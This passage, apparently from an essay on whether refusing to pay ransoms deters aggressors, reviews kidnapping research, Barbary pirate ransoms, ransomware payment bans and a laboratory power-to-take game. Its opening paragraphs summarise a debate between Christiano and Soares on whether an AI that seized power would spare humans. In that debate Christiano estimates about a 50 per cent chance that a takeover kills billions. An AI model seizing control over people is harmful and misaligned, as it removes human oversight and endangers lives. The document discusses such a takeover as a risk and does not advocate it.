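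Christiano's evidence is that humans developed some concern for weak creatures although evolution wasn't selecting for it, and that AIs learn partly by imitating humans. He admits that humans are only one example. Soares agrees that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences in exactly the right way could well give them a good future. But he thinks most ways of caring about somebody's preferences would not keep people alive. He also doubts that humans care in the way Christiano means. Given five dollars to spend on fish, Soares would rather help them develop until they understood friendship than give them what they want now.

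Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. An AI that cared slightly about people might kill many of them while fighting for control, or because sparing them would require a bigger sacrifice than it was willing to make.

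## Evidence from kidnapping, ransomware and laboratory experiments

If a policy of refusing protects people only from aggressors who depend on payment, kidnappers who want only money should lose interest in people for whom nobody ever pays. Kidnappers who also gain by holding or killing a captive, like the bandits of case C, should be harder to deter. To test this, researchers need to know who paid, who was at risk, and what the captors would have gained from a captive nobody paid for. Most studies leave out the last of these.

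### Kidnappers whom nobody pays

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, dates the American policy of refusing concessions to terrorists to March 1973. The group Black September had taken two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who shot Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard his remarks on the news and killed both diplomats hours later.

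According to Jenkins, a group that gets no ransom can still use a hostage to attract publicity, shield itself from bombing or embarrass a government, or it can kill the hostage to impress recruits. Such a group resembles the bandits of case B or case C, because an American captive is worth something to it even if the US government never pays. A gang that only wants cash is closer to case A, because guarding a captive costs money and killing him brings in none.

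The strongest evidence that paying encourages kidnapping comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The study used a statistical model that detects when the rate of kidnappings changed, and applied it to three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they don't pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany and Italy. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was between 26 and 57 per cent.

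Jenkins also gives the study's figures for how often kidnappers won concessions.

| Nationality of the hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries with a reputation for paying | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Concession rates differ less between countries than their reputations suggest. Kidnappers won concessions in about one in ten American cases after 2001, and in fewer than one in four cases involving the ten countries that supposedly pay. Eight of those ten belong to the European Union, so the results for the ten countries and for the European Union aren't independent evidence.

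The American figures include concessions that other people made. The policy binds only the US government, which has let families, employers and foreign governments pay for American hostages. A kidnapper who expects a ransom from the victim's employer has no reason to care that the government has vowed not to pay. The government has also broken its own rule, as when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but kidnappers took others in the meantime.

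Simple counts of victims seem to contradict Brandt and colleagues. In a database of terrorist incidents that Jenkins used, kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies of refusal, head the list. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the Washington think tank New America, counts 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons among Western hostages taken since 2001. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

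These counts are weak evidence against deterrence because they don't adjust for how many people of each nationality lived or travelled within the kidnappers' reach, and there may have been more Americans to kidnap. Kidnappings of Americans also averaged only eight a year and ranged from one to nineteen, so it is hard to tell whether the policy had any effect. Concessions could still lead to more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues argue, even though Americans are the most frequent victims.

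The two sides disagree about how kidnappers choose their victims. Jenkins discusses a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who concluded that jihadist groups often took whoever they came across. Criminal gangs in some countries also seize anyone they can and sell their captives on. If kidnappers don't know a traveller's nationality until they have caught him, his government's reputation for refusing ransom can't keep him safe. It may still reduce the number of kidnappings, since kidnappers will make less on average if more governments refuse to pay.

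Another difficulty for Brandt and colleagues is that ransoms and kidnappings could rise together for some other reason. Several al-Qaeda kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French colonies in North Africa, where Jenkins says Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. A group that grows stronger in such a region will take more Europeans and may also bargain harder. In a statistical model, kidnappings caused by the group's growth could then look like an effect of the ransoms.

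### Captors who gain from a killing

Neither Jenkins nor Brandt and colleagues separate captors who want only ransom from captors who gain in other ways. Brandt and colleagues set out to study terrorists who seek concessions, but a group that wants a ransom may also benefit from a televised execution. Brandt and colleagues expect kidnappers to keep taking Americans and Britons because of grievances and the publicity these kidnappings bring. Jenkins suggests removing the cash ransom cases from the data and counting how often kidnappers made demands on the American government itself. This would come closer to a test, but he leaves it to later research.

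The closest thing to a comparison is data on what happens to hostages after their capture. In the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. They killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6 per cent of the British hostages they held. Jenkins notes that some of those other kidnappers wanted cash, which private parties paid. We would expect this difference if jihadists had more to gain from killing, but the payments could also explain it, and hostility towards countries that were fighting the jihadists could explain part of it.

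Hostages are less likely to be freed if their government refuses to pay ransom. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. These figures can't show whether refusing to pay was a mistake, because they leave out people the kidnappers decided not to take.

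Killing one hostage may also help a group collect ransoms for others. Jenkins points out that groups holding captives of several nationalities may kill some of them to pressure the governments and families still negotiating. The Islamic State ransomed some hostages and executed others. If it executed Americans partly to frighten Europeans into paying, it was enforcing a threat, as Nesov imagined threateners doing across many farms. In that case, the killings looked profitable in themselves, but part of their value came from ransoms paid for other hostages. If all governments had refused to pay, they might have deterred some killings that the Americans and British could not deter alone.

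Three Latin American countries dealt differently with kidnappings around 1970. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to release prisoners for an American adviser, and Tupamaro guerrillas killed him. They kept kidnapping people for publicity, often without making any demand. Argentina also refused to release prisoners, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

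This fits the prediction fairly well. In Brazil, meeting kidnappers' demands led to larger ones. In Argentina, refusal led kidnappers who wanted money to target others who would pay. Refusal had less effect on kidnappers in Uruguay who wanted attention. But three countries are too few to show that the policies caused these results, and by the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the governments' brutal destruction of the guerrilla groups.

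He thinks catching kidnappers matters more than refusing to pay them. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnappers there are likely to end up in prison and the crime is rare. The risk of arrest deters an aggressor whatever he hopes to gain. It can also make refusal more effective. The bandits of case C raid whatever the farms' policy. If patrols raised their approach cost from 15 sacks to 35, a raid would leave them 5 sacks worse off than staying at home, so they would come only if more than one farm in four paid.

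Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings. They attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists among the terrorist groups. People who are willing to die for a cause may care less about the danger of a mission than a gang that kidnaps for money.

### Captives who could work

An unransomed captive was still worth something to the Barbary pirates, who raided ships and coasts from North Africa. His owner could put him to work or sell him, and captives with a skill such as carpentry sold for more. In *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) studied how Spanish missions bought captives back. They used notaries' records of 4,680 captives whom 22 missions ransomed in Algiers between 1575 and 1692.

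Spanish negotiators had instructions to take their time and show no interest in the captives they most wanted. Sometimes they left people behind because the price was too high, even though the next mission might be years away. Captors could infer from this that the Spanish did not value a captive highly. The study finds that each additional year in captivity lowered a ransom by about 8 per cent, while each additional year of age at capture lowered it by only about 1 per cent.

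A simple comparison of long and short captivities gives a much smaller fall, also about 1 per cent a year. Ambrus and colleagues got the larger figure by using the distance between a captive's home and the ports and cities where the Spanish missions were based. News and money travelled slowly, so captives from distant towns tended to wait longer for reasons unrelated to their value. The result assumes that captors couldn't distinguish this delay from deliberate stalling and that distance affected prices in no other way. For 908 captives, the records show how much money had come from home, and allowing for this gives similar results.

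The researchers also estimated a model in which the captor names a price each time a mission arrives and the Spanish either accept it or wait. In the model, a captor's opening price was about 65 per cent of what the typical captive was worth to the Spanish, and it fell to 40 per cent by the sixth mission. Keeping the captive, the attack value in the earlier examples, was worth about a quarter as much to the captor as the captive was worth to the Spanish. The standard error of that figure is larger than the estimate, so the true value may have been almost nothing or twice the estimate.

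Of the total gain from a ransom, the captors received 32 per cent and the Spanish kept 54 per cent, while delay wasted the other 14 per cent. The captors did worse than under an even split but better than under the ROSE value, which would have given them little more than the captive was already worth to them. In the model, the Spanish did well because only they knew how much they were prepared to pay. If the captors had been able to make one final offer and stick to it, they would have received 45 per cent and the Spanish 36, but more negotiations would have failed and the waste would have grown to 19 per cent. Most captives in the records missed at least one mission before they were ransomed, which Ambrus and colleagues take as a sign that the captors could not commit to a final offer.

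The study is about prices, so it doesn't show whether the pirates would have stopped raiding if Spain had refused to pay. By its estimates, a captive whom nobody would ransom was still worth something, though less than half the opening price. The pirates also sold the cargoes they captured. Raids might have been worthwhile even without ransoms, depending on what ships and crews cost, which the study does not estimate.

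Refusal might also have reduced what a captive was worth as a slave. Buyers in the Algiers slave market examined captives' bodies and possessions for signs of rank, because a captive of higher rank could bring a larger ransom. Part of the price one slave owner paid another therefore reflected the ransom the buyer hoped to get from Spain. If nobody had ever ransomed captives, buyers would have paid only for the value of their work. Similarly, a gang can profit by selling hostages to a terrorist group without collecting a ransom itself, but only because the group or a later buyer expects to profit from them.

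Ambrus and colleagues think their results apply better to Somali pirates than to the Islamic State, because executing a hostage might have propaganda value for the group that negotiators can't easily estimate. They repeat a press report that ransoms made up 20 per cent of the Islamic State's revenue, but New America puts them at no more than 4 per cent of its income in 2014. If the lower figure is right, ending ransoms completely would have cost the group little, though it could still have removed the main reason for taking some hostages.

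### Stolen files and bans on payment

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. An attacker who only locks files gets nothing from a victim who refuses. In double extortion, the attacker first copies the files and also threatens to publish or sell them. This gives the victim another reason to pay, but it doesn't necessarily make the attacker a taker. Publishing a company's emails hurts the company but earns the attacker nothing, unless it frightens later victims into paying. The copied files are worth taking in themselves, like the grain in the barn, only if somebody would buy them.

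Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion costs the attacker 20,000 dollars and he demands 200,000. If he can't sell the files to anyone else, he breaks even when one victim in ten pays. If he can sell them for 5,000 dollars after a refusal, he breaks even when one in thirteen pays. At a resale price of 30,000 dollars, he profits even if nobody pays, so a ban on ransoms would not deter him.

A ban on payment works like the bond that the farmers gave their neighbour, except that the law imposes it on everyone. When nobody else would buy the files, the ban prevents an attack only if few enough victims break the law. If the ban cut the share of victims who pay from 30 per cent to 12 per cent, the attacker's average profit would drop from 40,000 dollars to 4,000, but he would still attack. Victims who obeyed the law would be no less likely to be attacked, and they would lose their files. Attackers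 whose intrusions cost more than 24,000 dollars would give up, so the ban may stop some groups even if it fails to stop others.

A ban on ransom payments that covered only hospitals, for example, would protect them if attackers chose their victims carefully and knew about the law. It would do little against an attacker who sends the same malicious email to thousands of addresses and learns only afterwards who opened it. The same problem arises with kidnappers who learn a traveller's nationality only after capturing him.

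Elhauge's objection to banning deals with people who would do the harm anyway is weaker for stolen files than for grain. After bandits are paid, only half the grain is left in the barn, but a copied file is worth as much to a buyer after the ransom as before. An attacker who could sell it for $30,000 can take the ransom and sell it too, unless he fears for his reputation. A ban would therefore deprive the victim only of an unreliable promise of secrecy. It could hurt the victim much more if the files are locked and there is no other copy.

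Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for kidnapped people for a time, with little apparent effect. He gives no figures and doesn't say how many families obeyed. He warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn the victims' relatives into criminals, whom few prosecutors would want to charge. Companies might be easier to police, because they keep accounts and employ people who could report an illegal payment, but a company about to go bankrupt might still take the risk.

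### Taking without a demand

Laboratory experimenters can fix exactly what an aggressor gains. Bosman and van Winden studied a game in which one player simply takes from the other in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (2000), which they published two years later as *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*. The 78 participants, nearly all students in Amsterdam, first spent half an hour earning money at a computer task. Most earned 15 guilders, or about 7.50 dollars. The experimenters then paired them at random and let one player in each pair choose what share of the other's earnings to take.

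The second player couldn't refuse, but could destroy any part of their own earnings before the transfer, though not the first player's. If the first player had claimed 70 per cent of 15 guilders, the second could keep 4.50 or destroy all 15, so that neither got any of it. A second player who cared only about money would never destroy anything unless the first had claimed all of it, so a first player who expected this could safely claim 99 per cent.

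The 39 players who could take from another player claimed 58.5 per cent on average. The most common claim was 70 per cent, and only three players claimed nothing. Eight of the players who faced a claim destroyed some of their earnings, and seven of those destroyed all or nearly all. All eight were among the 19 players who faced claims of 70 per cent or more.

This resistance made the largest claims less profitable than smaller ones. In the individual results that Bosman and van Winden report, the eleven takers who claimed between half and two thirds gained an average of about 8.80 guilders, and the eleven who claimed exactly 70 per cent gained about 8.20. The eight who claimed 75 per cent or more gained only about 4.60, because five of their victims destroyed the money. Takers who held back said they did so because they expected victims to destroy the money if the claim was very high.

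Farmers known to be willing to burn their own barn could discourage raiders in the same way. In the experiment, the risk of destruction seems to have limited how much people took without stopping them from taking. Destroying their earnings cost the victims little, since a player who had lost 80 per cent gave up only the remaining 20 per cent. A family that might save half its harvest by paying raiders would give up more by burning its barn.

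Some players resisted without a bond or a public oath. They had no reputation to build, because they played only once and nobody outside the pair could see what they had done. Those who destroyed money reported much more irritation and contempt than those who did not, which supports Schwarz's suggestion that pride can make someone resist even when it costs him money. Pride was an unreliable defence, though, because most victims of large claims still kept what they could, and some said they had been tempted to destroy it but needed the money.

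Victims' expectations also mattered. Only 22 victims said they had expected a particular claim, and of these, only those who had expected a smaller claim destroyed anything. Bosman and van Winden estimate that victims became more likely than not to destroy something once a claim exceeded their expectation by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who takes the customary amount may therefore meet less resistance than a newcomer who takes the same. But the researchers asked about expectations only after the game, and the sample is very small.

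The experiment had 39 pairs playing for a few dollars, so it can't show how people would behave if their food or their lives were at stake. It also includes only aggressors who profit directly from taking, so it doesn't compare them with people making pure threats. To make that comparison, experimenters could let aggressors see a victim's policy before deciding whether to pay an entry fee and make a demand. In one version, carrying out the threat would cost the aggressor money, and in another it would bring in some of the victim's earnings. If the distinction is right, a known policy of refusal should keep aggressors away in the first version, and it should do the same in the second whenever the loot is worth less than the entry fee.
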